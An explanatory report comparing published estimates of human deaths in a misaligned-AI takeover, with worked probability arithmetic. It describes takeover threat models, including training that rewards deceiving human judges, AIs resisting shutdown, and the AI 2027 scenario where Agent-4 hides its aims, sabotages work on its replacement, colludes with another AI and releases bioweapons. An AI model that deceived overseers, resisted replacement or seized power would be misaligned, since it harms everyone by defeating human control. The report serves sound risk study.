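# How many people would survive an AI takeover or an AI expansion into space

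## What is meant by takeover, survival and extinction

Some researchers think that AI systems more capable than people could one day take power from them. These researchers disagree widely about what would then happen to the roughly eight billion people alive. Some expect everyone to die. Others expect a large part of humanity to survive, or expect the AIs to build mostly in space and leave people on Earth alone. Part of the disagreement is about facts that nobody can check yet, such as how an AI would treat people once they could no longer stop it. Another part is about words, because writers use "doom", "extinction" and "catastrophe" for anything from a million deaths to the end of the species.

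### Why AI systems might seize power

The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose aims go seriously against what their developers intended. Holden Karnofsky explains how such aims could arise in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He uses "aim" in a sense that doesn't require desire. The chess computer Deep Blue desired nothing, but it aimed at checkmate because it picked moves that fitted into a plan for reaching it.

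Developers train AI systems largely by trial and error. A system tries something, gets feedback on how well it did, and adjusts. When people give the feedback, they sometimes get it wrong because they hold mistaken beliefs. A system that has learned to give whatever answer the human judge will find correct scores as well as an honest system when the judge is right, and better when the judge is wrong. Training therefore rewards deception slightly more than honesty, without anyone intending it.

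Karnofsky then argues that an AI system is more likely to achieve its aims, whatever they are, if nobody can switch it off, and that control of the whole world would help with almost any ambitious aim. A system could therefore seek power without hating people. He assumes throughout that developers race ahead with methods like today's and take no specific countermeasures, so his argument leaves open how far precautions would change the result. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report also makes a conditional claim, that AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control if they become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

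### Takeover and disempowerment

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of every civilization that began on Earth, with no group of humans controlling the AIs. An AI that captures only one country has therefore not taken over. The definition also excludes a coup in which a general overthrows a government with the help of obedient AIs, however much it harms the public.

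Greenblatt leaves out two further kinds of case. The first is AIs gaining power through payment or trade with people, where the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. For example, AI-run firms might buy up land, factories and power stations over thirty years, pay what they promised, and end up owning nearly everything. This would not be a takeover in his sense, but it would be if the firms broke their promises as soon as they held the factories. The second is futures in which an appreciable share of the power is held by uploads, which are running computer copies of people's minds and would require detailed brain scans.

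Both exclusions probably remove cases that go comparatively well for people. An AI that honours its bargains may continue to do so, and a ruler who was once human may retain some concern for other humans. A fatality estimate for takeover in Greenblatt's sense therefore does not cover every future in which machines run the world.

Disempowerment is the wider term, meaning that humans lose control over the future, whether or not they stay alive. Every takeover disempowers people, but they could also lose control without one, as in the example of the firms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who warn that the danger may come from many interacting social systems as each moves away from human influence.

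### Four questions that people run together

Whether an AI takes over, whether everyone dies, what share of people die and whether humans keep control over the future are different questions, and answering one settles less about the others than it seems to. An AI could seize all power and harm nobody, leaving eight billion people alive but powerless. A weaker AI could release a pandemic in a bid for power, kill a billion people and lose. Humans would still be in charge, but more people would have died than in many imaginable successful takeovers.

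In this report, extinction means that every human dies as a result of the takeover. Greenblatt adds a time limit of 300 years. Some limit is necessary because every species eventually dies out. He does not count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to become something very unlike humans.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting contest whose organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. A takeover that left 4,000 people alive in bunkers would count as extinction in the contest but not under Greenblatt's definition.

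"Existential risk" is a broader term than "extinction". Nick Bostrom's definition, which *Extinction of the human species* repeats, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves also rejects equating existential catastrophe with human extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, a takeover that killed no one could still be an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential.

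The question about the share of people who die needs an average. Expected fatalities are the share who die, averaged over all outcomes and weighted by the probability of each. If outcome 1 has probability p₁ and kills a share f₁ of humanity, outcome 2 has probability p₂ and kills a share f₂, and so on, then:

expected fatalities = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

Takeovers with very different outcomes can have the same expected fatalities. Suppose one takeover is certain to kill half of humanity. Its expected fatalities are 1 × 50% = 50%, or four billion people. Suppose another has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of killing nobody. Its expected fatalities are 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0%, which is also 50%. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths among people now alive might be nearly indifferent between the two. Someone who cares about later generations will much prefer the first,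 because four billion survivors can have descendants. Humans lose control in both cases, even if nobody dies.

Because extinction kills everyone, its probability cannot exceed the expected share of people killed. A forecaster who expects 50% fatalities could put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 50%.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

An unconditional probability is the chance that something happens, all things considered. A conditional probability is the chance that it happens if something else does. Greenblatt asks a conditional question: supposing that misaligned AIs take over, what fraction of people will die? He can answer it without any view on whether a takeover is likely. The two kinds of estimate connect by multiplication:

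chance of extinction through takeover = chance of takeover × chance of extinction if there is a takeover

Two forecasters can give the same probability of extinction from an AI takeover while disagreeing about how likely a takeover is and how likely it would be to cause extinction. Suppose one thinks a takeover is 80% likely and would have a 10% chance of causing extinction, while the other thinks a takeover is 10% likely and would have an 80% chance of causing extinction. Both put the overall probability at 8%. A newspaper report that the second forecaster "puts extinction at 80%" would leave out the condition that a takeover happens, making the figure ten times too large.

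This kind of slip is common with "p(doom)", slang for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will bring disaster. Some people use it to mean extinction, others permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it. Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people who don't specify the event end up talking past each other, and recent public statements support his argument.

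Sources on AI risk refer to different events. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, rightly warns against reading the answers as forecasts of extinction alone. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, refers to extinction, but the article quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a different event, a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". At the mild end, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports on an expert panel whose definition of catastrophe could be met by a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or by 100 billion dollars in losses with no deaths.

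The estimates also cover different causes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a much-quoted figure for the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. The passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* shows that his figure combines failures of the AI itself with failures of people, organizations and states. The risk of a human group using an obedient AI to cause mass death therefore adds to his figure but doesn't affect Greenblatt's.

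Estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone also cover different periods. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave the BBC an estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The podcaster Lex Fridman, by King's account, apparently means at any point in the future. News coverage can also omit the period. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has no time frame, while Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* adds that the researcher meant the next ten years.

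The conditions attached to a forecast are easy to overlook. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that everyone dies, they mean that this will happen if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. Their claim is compatible with thinking that governments may yet prevent that, and it does not conflict with Hinton's figure, which is unconditional. A single added word can also affect the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard, whose organisers used the AI Impacts question but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". The audience gave much higher answers than the AI researchers had. The added word may partly explain this, but so may the audience's choice to attend, the fixed answer bands, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys,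 so the gap does not measure how far opinion has moved.

Numbers can still be useful. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant objected that "p(doom)" blurs takeover, extinction, extinction through takeover and the loss of all future value, but the thread also contains a defence of asking people for their probability of AI takeover. Another participant, who was more sceptical, warned that two people who each report an average of seven may assume they agree even though their underlying data do not overlap. That is a good reason to ask for the reasoning along with the number. For deaths in a takeover, much of that reasoning concerns how people would die.

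### Three routes to death

Greenblatt distinguishes three reasons why people might die in a takeover. The most direct is that killing people helps the AIs gain or keep power. An AI might find a takeover easier with much of the population dead, or its hold on power afterwards might be so weak that survivors remain a threat. He also includes deaths from failed takeover attempts. How many people die for this reason depends largely on how strong the AIs are, since an AI with an overwhelming advantage has less need to kill anyone.

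The second route, industrial expansion, involves no intention to kill. It is very fast growth of machine-run mining, manufacturing and energy use, on Earth and then in space. This growth could destroy the conditions people need to live, much as a building site destroys an ants' nest. Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* that human bodies consist of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms", and that people depend on many more resources nearby. At its largest, the expansion might include a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun that capture much or all of its light. The reachable resources are all the matter and energy, in the solar system and beyond it, that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to. This report compares what an AI would give up by sparing people with that total.

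Finally, an AI might aim to kill or alter people. It could develop strange goals concerning humans because they feature so heavily in its training, or another party might pay it to carry out a threat. Greenblatt counts some alterations as deaths, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brains without their informed consent so that they approve of it. He considers this route unlikely but not negligible.

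Different ways an AI might kill people call for different remedies. An AI that cared slightly about human survival, enough to spend perhaps a billionth of its resources on it, might avoid killing people when it builds factories, if that took few enough resources. It could still kill billions while seizing power if sparing them put its victory at risk, and such a weak preference would do little to offset a strong aim to harm people.

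Adding the death rates from each route would also count some people twice. If the seizure of power killed 20% of people and industrial expansion then killed half of the survivors, the total would be 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60% rather than 70%. Greenblatt accounts for this by estimating deaths from the seizure of power only for futures in which industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

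## Published estimates of how many people would die

In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives a number for each of the three routes to death. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about 50% of the people now alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He builds both figures from smaller guesses, so a reader who disagrees with one guess can replace it and recalculate the total. Most other published estimates are a single percentage, often for a different event.

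### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone unless the AIs had a motive to prevent this. A weak motive might be enough, either a small preference of their own or compensation from other civilizations. He estimates an 85% chance that they would have such a motive.

A motive can exist and still fail. Rival AIs might be racing to build factories, for example, and each might fear losing ground if it paused to shelter people. Greenblatt gives failures of this kind about a 20% chance, so:

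chance that a motive exists and suffices = 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. He then allows a 30% chance that the AIs care enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive. A motive that strong would probably be enough even in a race, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the product to 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. Because some AIs may also not want to expand quickly, he raises his estimate to a 75% chance that industrial expansion does not kill a high fraction of people.

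In the other 25% of takeovers, a high fraction of people die, including the 15% of takeovers in which everyone dies. Greenblatt's expected deaths from industry consist of 15 percentage points from extinction, 7 from futures in which a high fraction die but some people survive, and 7 from futures with smaller losses, for a total of 29%, which he rounds to 30%. The middle group makes up 10% of takeovers, so his figures imply that an average of 70% of people die in that group and about 9% in the mildest group.

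In giving 15% for extinction, he seems to assume, without saying so, that an AI which cares slightly about people, but too little to protect most of them, will nearly always leave somebody alive. The chance that no motive exists is 15%, and the chance that a motive exists but fails is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%. These add up to 28%, which he lowers to 25% because some AIs will not expand quickly. If having no motive leads to extinction, as he says, those cases account for 13 or 14 of the 15 points, leaving only one or two for the cases in which a motive fails.

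AIs that actively aim to kill or alter people add less to the total. Greenblatt estimates an 8% chance that such AIs cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they cause extinction.

In futures where industry does not cause human extinction, he expects the seizure of power to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. He thinks it could kill most people or almost nobody.

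Adding 15%, 4% and 5% gives a 24% chance of extinction, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of takeovers he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together:

expected fatalities = 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% = 51%

That is about four billion people. Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached the 35%, but his other figures support it if the three routes are independent. A random person would have a 71% chance of surviving industrial expansion, about a 93% chance of surviving an AI's active aims (if "many deaths" again means a loss of 70%), and a 75% chance of surviving the seizure of power.

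chance of surviving all three = 0.71 × 0.93 × 0.75 = 0.50

The same method gives a 78% chance (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) that humanity avoids extinction, and so a 22% chance of extinction. This is slightly below his 25%, partly because he rounds up and partly because simply adding the risks counts some futures twice.

### What happens when one guess changes

The table below changes one of Greenblatt's guesses at a time and keeps the rest. He publishes no formula, so the calculation requires some added assumptions. It treats the routes as independent. It also assumes that a tenth of the AIs that would otherwise cause mass death through industry never expand fast enough to do so, that a missing motive otherwise means extinction, and that a failed motive means extinction in about one case in eight and a loss of 70% in the others. With these assumptions, his inputs reproduce his figures for industry.

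| Change to Greenblatt's guesses | Chance of extinction | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 50% |
| Chance that a motive to spare people exists: 95%, up from 85% | 14% | 45% |
| Chance that a motive exists: 50% | 51% | 68% |
| Chance that a motive exists: 15% | 79% | 86% |
| Chance that the motive fails: 50%, up from 15% | 26% | 62% |
| Nobody survives when the motive fails | 32% | 52% |
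| AIs never actively aim to kill or alter people | 19% | 47% |
| Active aims are twice as deadly | 26% | 54% |
| The seizure of power kills nobody | 18% | 34% |
| The seizure kills 50% on average, up from 25%, with the same chance of extinction | 22% | 67% |
| The seizure has a 25% chance of causing extinction, up from 5% | 39% | 61% |

The chance of extinction depends mostly on whether the AIs have any motive to spare people. Each percentage point taken off the 85% chance that they do adds about 0.8 points to the chance of extinction and about half a point to expected fatalities. Doubling the deaths in the seizure of power adds 17 points to expected fatalities but need not affect the chance of extinction. Two people could therefore expect the same number of deaths but disagree about the chance of extinction, if one thinks Greenblatt is too hopeful about AI motives and the other thinks he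 underestimates the violence of a takeover.

The row with a 15% chance of a motive corresponds to an objection from a reader who replied to the notes on Redwood Research's site. The reader shared much of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Changing that one guess is enough to turn a forecast of probable human survival into one of probable extinction. The reader gave 1% to preferences acquired in training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of the universe who had kept control of their AIs, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens.

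Assuming that the routes to death are independent probably makes the totals somewhat too high. An AI that cares a lot about people would be less likely to kill them by any route, and an indifferent one might kill them by several. Deaths by different routes would then tend to occur in the same futures, where some of the people killed by one route would otherwise have been killed by another.

### How Greenblatt's figures have moved

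Greenblatt published a more pessimistic estimate in 2023, in the comments on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimated a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people if they took over, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die if the AIs killed that many. Together these imply about a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover. He did not count it as killing if the AIs froze everyone's brains and revived them later, or if they let people live out a normal lifespan and then let civilization end.

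When another participant asked why the figure was so high, given his arguments for survival, he said that on reflection he was closer to one third than 50%. He later edited the original comment to say that mass death and extinction were notably less likely than he had written, with perhaps a 40% chance that more than half of humanity dies and a 20% chance that more than 99% does. Those chances put the expected share of people killed between about 30% and 70%, depending on how many die within each group of outcomes. The 50% in his 2025 notes is in the middle of that range, but his 25% for extinction is higher than the 20% the edited comment gives for more than 99% dying.

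In the discussion that followed the September 2025 notes published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that he was perhaps a bit less optimistic after more reflection. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at 25%. If the extinction figure also refers to industrial expansion alone, for which he had previously said 15%, the calculation behind the table gives a total chance of extinction of about 32% and expected fatalities of about 57%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

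In that discussion he also gives different probabilities that AIs would care about people for their own sake. In one reply he gives 35% for AIs caring enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive. In another he gives roughly 50% for AIs being "slightly kind" in the sense needed, and an edit to that reply puts both kindness and trade above 50%. He wrote both replies after the notes, so the notes didn't replace either figure. The figures may differ because he used different thresholds for caring, or just because he holds the numbers loosely.

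The reply with the 35% also gives 75% for the chance that trade would supply an incentive. If kindness and trade were independent, the chance of having at least one would be:

1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 0.84

This almost exactly matches the 85% in the notes, but the match makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. Greenblatt attaches two conditions to the 75%: the AIs must care about trade with distant civilizations, and nobody else must offer more for a different outcome. If there is a two-thirds chance that both conditions hold, the 75% falls to 50%, and the chance that the AIs have at least one motive, kindness or trade, falls to about 68%. The chance of extinction then rises to about 37%, and expected fatalities to about 59%. He also agrees that kindness and trade are correlated, since evidence that humans would not bother to rescue other humans would count against both. This correlation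 further lowers the chance that the AIs have at least one of the two motives.

### Christiano's even odds

Paul Christiano gave a similar estimate two years before Greenblatt's notes. In his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He also complained that Soares had failed to explain why the chance was closer to 50% than to 1%.

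That same year Christiano published a longer list of his views on "doom". He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 points were for takeovers by AIs that humans build, and 7 were for later takeovers by AIs that other AIs build. He put the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. Dividing one by the other gives:

11% ÷ 22% = 50%

By "most" he meant more than half of humanity, a higher threshold than "billions of deaths", since two billion deaths would leave about three quarters of people alive. He told a reader that the chance of more than half dying was fairly close to his estimate of the average share who would die, so his estimate of that share given a takeover is also around 50%. The 11% covers only deaths within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so counting slower deaths would raise the conditional figure somewhat.

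Christiano also gave two figures that people could mistake for this one. He estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within those ten years from any cause, including wars and terrorism that AI makes more destructive, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period, whether or not many people die. His "p(doom)" could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome "doom" means.

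### Levin's 89%

John Clark Levin published a response to Greenblatt in 2026. He expects either few deaths or nearly total death, because he thinks that people would fight back and either win early or lose everything. He divides the possibilities as follows:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny remnant of humanity living in zoo-like captivity
- 8% for AIs killing more than 1% but less than 99% of people
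- 63% for AIs killing less than 1%

He then puts expected fatalities, given a takeover, at around 89%. This seems impossible at first, because if all three lines described takeovers and the middle group lost half its people on average, expected fatalities would be about 33% (29% plus 4% plus a fraction of a point).

The 89% makes sense if the 63% consists of futures without a takeover, where people keep control or the AI is benign. A conditional estimate leaves those futures out and divides by what remains:

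(29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 = 89%

The exact match suggests that Levin calculated it this way. His figures would then mean that a takeover has a 37% chance of happening and that almost every takeover kills people. The result depends heavily on that second assumption. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the result would be 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. If 29 of them were, it would be 33 ÷ 66, or 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. Levin's middle group could also include failed takeover attempts, which the calculation would have to exclude too.

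So the gap between 89% and 50% depends heavily on how often AIs would take power without killing many people, and Levin gives no separate number for that. He also gives no number for extinction in the strict sense, because his 29% includes captivity. On this reading of his figures, the chance of extinction given a takeover is at most 78%, and it is lower if captivity is at all likely.

### The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares

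In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast that superhuman AI, if built, would almost certainly kill everyone. Their main reason, which Soares gave on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is that AIs that care nothing for people will tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for their own ends.

Greenblatt agrees with that conditional statement. His 85% is a guess about how likely its condition is to fail, either because the AIs care a little or because somebody pays them to act as if they did. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right aims. Replacing the 85% with a very low figure moves the result most of the way from Greenblatt's forecast to the book's.

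Soares and Greenblatt also count different things as survival. In comments on his 2023 essay, Soares called it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and said he was not confidently arguing against some small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he would still say that an AI had killed people if it replaced humanity with an improved imitation. Greenblatt does not count uploading as death if the person would accept it on reflection. Two people who expect the same events could therefore report different death tolls. Greenblatt says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his numbers, because he expects that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would keep most of them physically alive.

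### Surveys and polls

Surveys gather more opinions, but most of their questions are not about how many people would die. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, did separate extinction from catastrophe. It defined extinction as a population below 5,000 and catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 12% chance of catastrophe. Among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, the medians were 0.38% and 2.1%.

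In both groups, the figure for extinction is between a sixth and a quarter of the figure for catastrophe. The participants evidently thought that most AI disasters big enough to kill 800 million people would not cause extinction. This gives some support for treating the two outcomes separately, but the forecasts don't estimate deaths in a takeover, because a catastrophe could come from human misuse of AI, and a takeover that killed 5% of people would not count as a catastrophe. The forecasts also predate most of the recent progress in AI.

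The AI Impacts survey of AI researchers has a much larger sample, but it combines extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment. Astral Codex Ten (2023) gives the median answer as 5–10%. Because the question covers both outcomes, a researcher who answers 5% may put the chance of extinction from AI lower than that, but cannot consistently put it higher.

The same article lists figures for individuals, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill to 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland and more than 90% for Yudkowsky. It gives Christiano's as 10–20%, well below the 46% on his own list for an irreversibly damaged future. None of these figures is conditional on a takeover, so Aaronson's 2% is compatible with any view about how many people would survive one.

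Scott Alexander has since published more precise estimates in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defines a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity, given the effort companies now put into safety, and a 50% chance if companies made only the effort that ordinary commercial incentives would produce. If the AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits its potential, such as partly misaligned AIs, a dictatorship or a war.

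Alexander's 20% measures something different from the 4% that Greenblatt gives to extinction from active aims. Alexander includes AIs that want people gone because people stand in the way of their plans, which Greenblatt would place under the seizure of power. Alexander's figure also covers all futures in which AIs pass the point of no return, including those with friendly AIs. It concerns what the AIs want, and he doesn't say how many people would die if they took over.

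A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, *quick polls on agi doom*, came closer to the question. Respondents separately estimated the chance of mass loss of life and the chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median answer was 15% for each. Someone who gave both of those answers, and who thought all the mass deaths would result from takeovers, would expect about half of all takeovers to kill people on a large scale.

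The resemblance to Christiano's and Greenblatt's 50% means very little, because only 12 people answered about mass death and only five to seven answered each of the later questions. Mass death could also happen without a takeover. The organiser's own answers were 15% for mass loss of life and 60% for disempowerment without it, so on the same reading only one takeover in five would kill people on a large scale. The poll's clearest finding is that about 80% of the 21 people who said what they would count as "doom" did not include disempowerment.

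None of these surveys asks what share of humanity would die if misaligned AIs took over. The only estimates are guesses by a few people who have thought about it.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Greenblatt and Christiano both express little confidence in their figures. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. When the editors of the forum LessWrong featured the notes, he said it was a pity that no better post on the topic existed. Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. One of Greenblatt's readers wondered whether people know enough to put a number on the question at all.

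Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates are not independent. They made their 2023 estimates in the same discussion of the same essay, and they rely on much the same arguments about small preferences and trade. Levin wrote in response to Greenblatt. If the shared arguments are wrong, several of the estimates lose their support.

The breakdown is more informative than the total because it shows which guesses matter most. Some of those guesses concern things that people can investigate, such as how a weak AI might try to seize power and how long it would take to move people to shelter. The total is uncertain. Over about two years, Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction went from 33% to no more than 20%, then to 25%, and perhaps above 30%, although no takeover had occurred to provide evidence. He thinks that even a move from 25% to 90% in expected fatalities should not change most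 people's actions much, because humanity would lose its control over the future in either case.

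## Deaths caused by the seizure of power

Greenblatt guesses that the seizure of power would kill about a quarter of humanity. The toll would depend largely on whether mass killing improved an AI's chances of taking and keeping power.

### When killing would help an AI

While an AI is trying to take over, people can bomb its data centres, cut off its electricity or set another AI against it. The AI could prevent this by killing them, and killing some of them might frighten the rest into giving in. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano mentions that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats.

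Mass killing also has disadvantages for an AI. Until it has enough robots, it needs people to run power stations, repair cables and make computer chips. It may need human allies to rent buildings and sign contracts. If governments noticed an attack early, they might work together despite their disputes and shut down every data centre they could reach.

A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Suppose an AI has a chance p of winning without mass killing and a chance q of winning with it. Suppose also that it would give up at most a share c of everything it hopes to win in order to keep people alive. If it maximises its expected winnings, it will kill when:

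q − p > c

If a pandemic would raise the AI's chance of winning from 90% to 95%, the AI would refrain only if it valued human survival at more than a twentieth of everything it hoped to win. An AI that already had a 99.9999999% chance of winning could raise that chance by at most one in a billion by killing people, so a very small preference for human survival could be enough to stop it.

Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects weaker AIs to be more lethal. Christiano thinks that a very powerful AI would gain a negligible benefit from killing people. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources on security.

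One of Greenblatt's readers used the same reasoning to argue against him. An AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Once it had enough robots to do without people, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan simpler and less dependent on luck. The reader argued that only an AI that became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly could safely leave people alive, and Greenblatt is among those who consider such a sudden jump unlikely. If AI improves gradually, the first systems able to attempt a takeover would be weak enough to have this reason to kill people. Greenblatt replied that an AI can also wait and build up its power before it does anything that people would resist.

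### The patient takeover in AI 2027

Greenblatt's example of such patience is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in 2025. In the "race" ending, one of two, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that an AI called Agent-4 is working against them. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

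In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup by December 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. Instead it gives officials excellent advice, trades political favours and mostly follows the rules, breaking them only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. The scenario suggests that December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

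During 2028, AIs in the United States and China persuade their own country's military that the other country is building terrible weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AIs direct human workers building factories, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is doing but makes a deal with it against the humans.

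In the passage that Cityview (2026), an Iowa magazine, quotes from the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, it finds the remaining humans too much of an obstacle and releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. It lets them spread unnoticed to almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours.

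Greenblatt points out that these deaths made almost no difference to the AIs' chances of taking over, because they had already won. Mass killing at any earlier point would have made events less predictable and could have provoked a stronger response. Under his classification, most of the deaths in 2030 result from industrial expansion, which includes killing people because they are mildly in the way. The AIs seize power with almost no bloodshed, then wipe out humanity more than two years later because they have no reason to spare anyone. AI 2027 compares Agent-4's concern for human preferences to most people's concern for those of insects. An equally patient AI that cared slightly about people might have let them live.

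The scenario also depends on the AI having enough time. If two committee members had changed their votes, Agent-4 would have had to choose between giving up and acting from a much weaker position. An AI that waits also risks being replaced by a newer model with different aims. Agent-4 avoids this by sabotaging research that would lead to its replacement, but a real system might not manage that. An AI that expects its developers to discover or retrain it soon has a stronger reason to use violence now. AI 2027 acknowledges that predicting the strategy of an AI smarter than people is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

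Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that the attack in 2030 would succeed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that only one side benefits from the scenario's years of extraordinary technical progress. He thinks a biological attack would be far less certain to kill everyone if people had powerful AI too.

In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued that people in AI 2027's race ending have no powerful AI on their side because they never work out how to make AIs loyal to anyone. He said somebody might eventually build a trustworthy one, but too late, and the AIs already in place might sabotage the work. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could tell if an AI was aligned. If they could, they would probably resist earlier, when they would have a better chance of winning but the AI would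 also have more reason to kill them.

### How far the comparison with coups holds

Greenblatt bases his relatively low estimate of deaths in the seizure of power partly on human coups, which he says typically kill only a small fraction of a country's people. He thinks avoiding bloodshed would often be the best strategy for an AI, as it is for human plotters. However, he gives no figures for coups and says he is only "moderately persuaded" by the argument.

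Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, so killing people reduces the value of winning, whereas an AI would not need a population. Greenblatt replied that a country that gets its income from minerals needs very few of its citizens, yet its coups are still fairly bloodless. Another reader answered that its leaders need foreign buyers, who might impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI that planned to take over the whole world would not need buyers, and killing nearly everyone would rid it of an intelligent enemy.

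How strong these objections are depends on when the AI would kill people. Before it has a robot workforce, an AI needs people even more than a dictator with a gold mine does, because they provide the electricity and repairs that keep it running. It also has good reason to avoid alarming them. The comparison with coups is fairly strong for this period, which in *AI 2027* includes at least part of 2028. Once machines can do all the work, the AI no longer needs subjects or customers. It still risks provoking resistance, but only while people can do serious damage. An AI could therefore seize power without bloodshed and still carry out mass killing a few years later.

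Comparisons with other events suggest different death tolls. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI, meaning groups of similar past events whose frequencies can be used to start a forecast. They include the effect of newly arrived species on other species, known threats of human extinction, the power of governments and companies, earlier inventions and defects in consumer products, but not coups.

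The starting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 0.01% to about 17%, with averages from about 0.03% to 4% depending on the method. The estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff concludes that AI is likely to gain far more control over the world than the odds of extinction alone would suggest.

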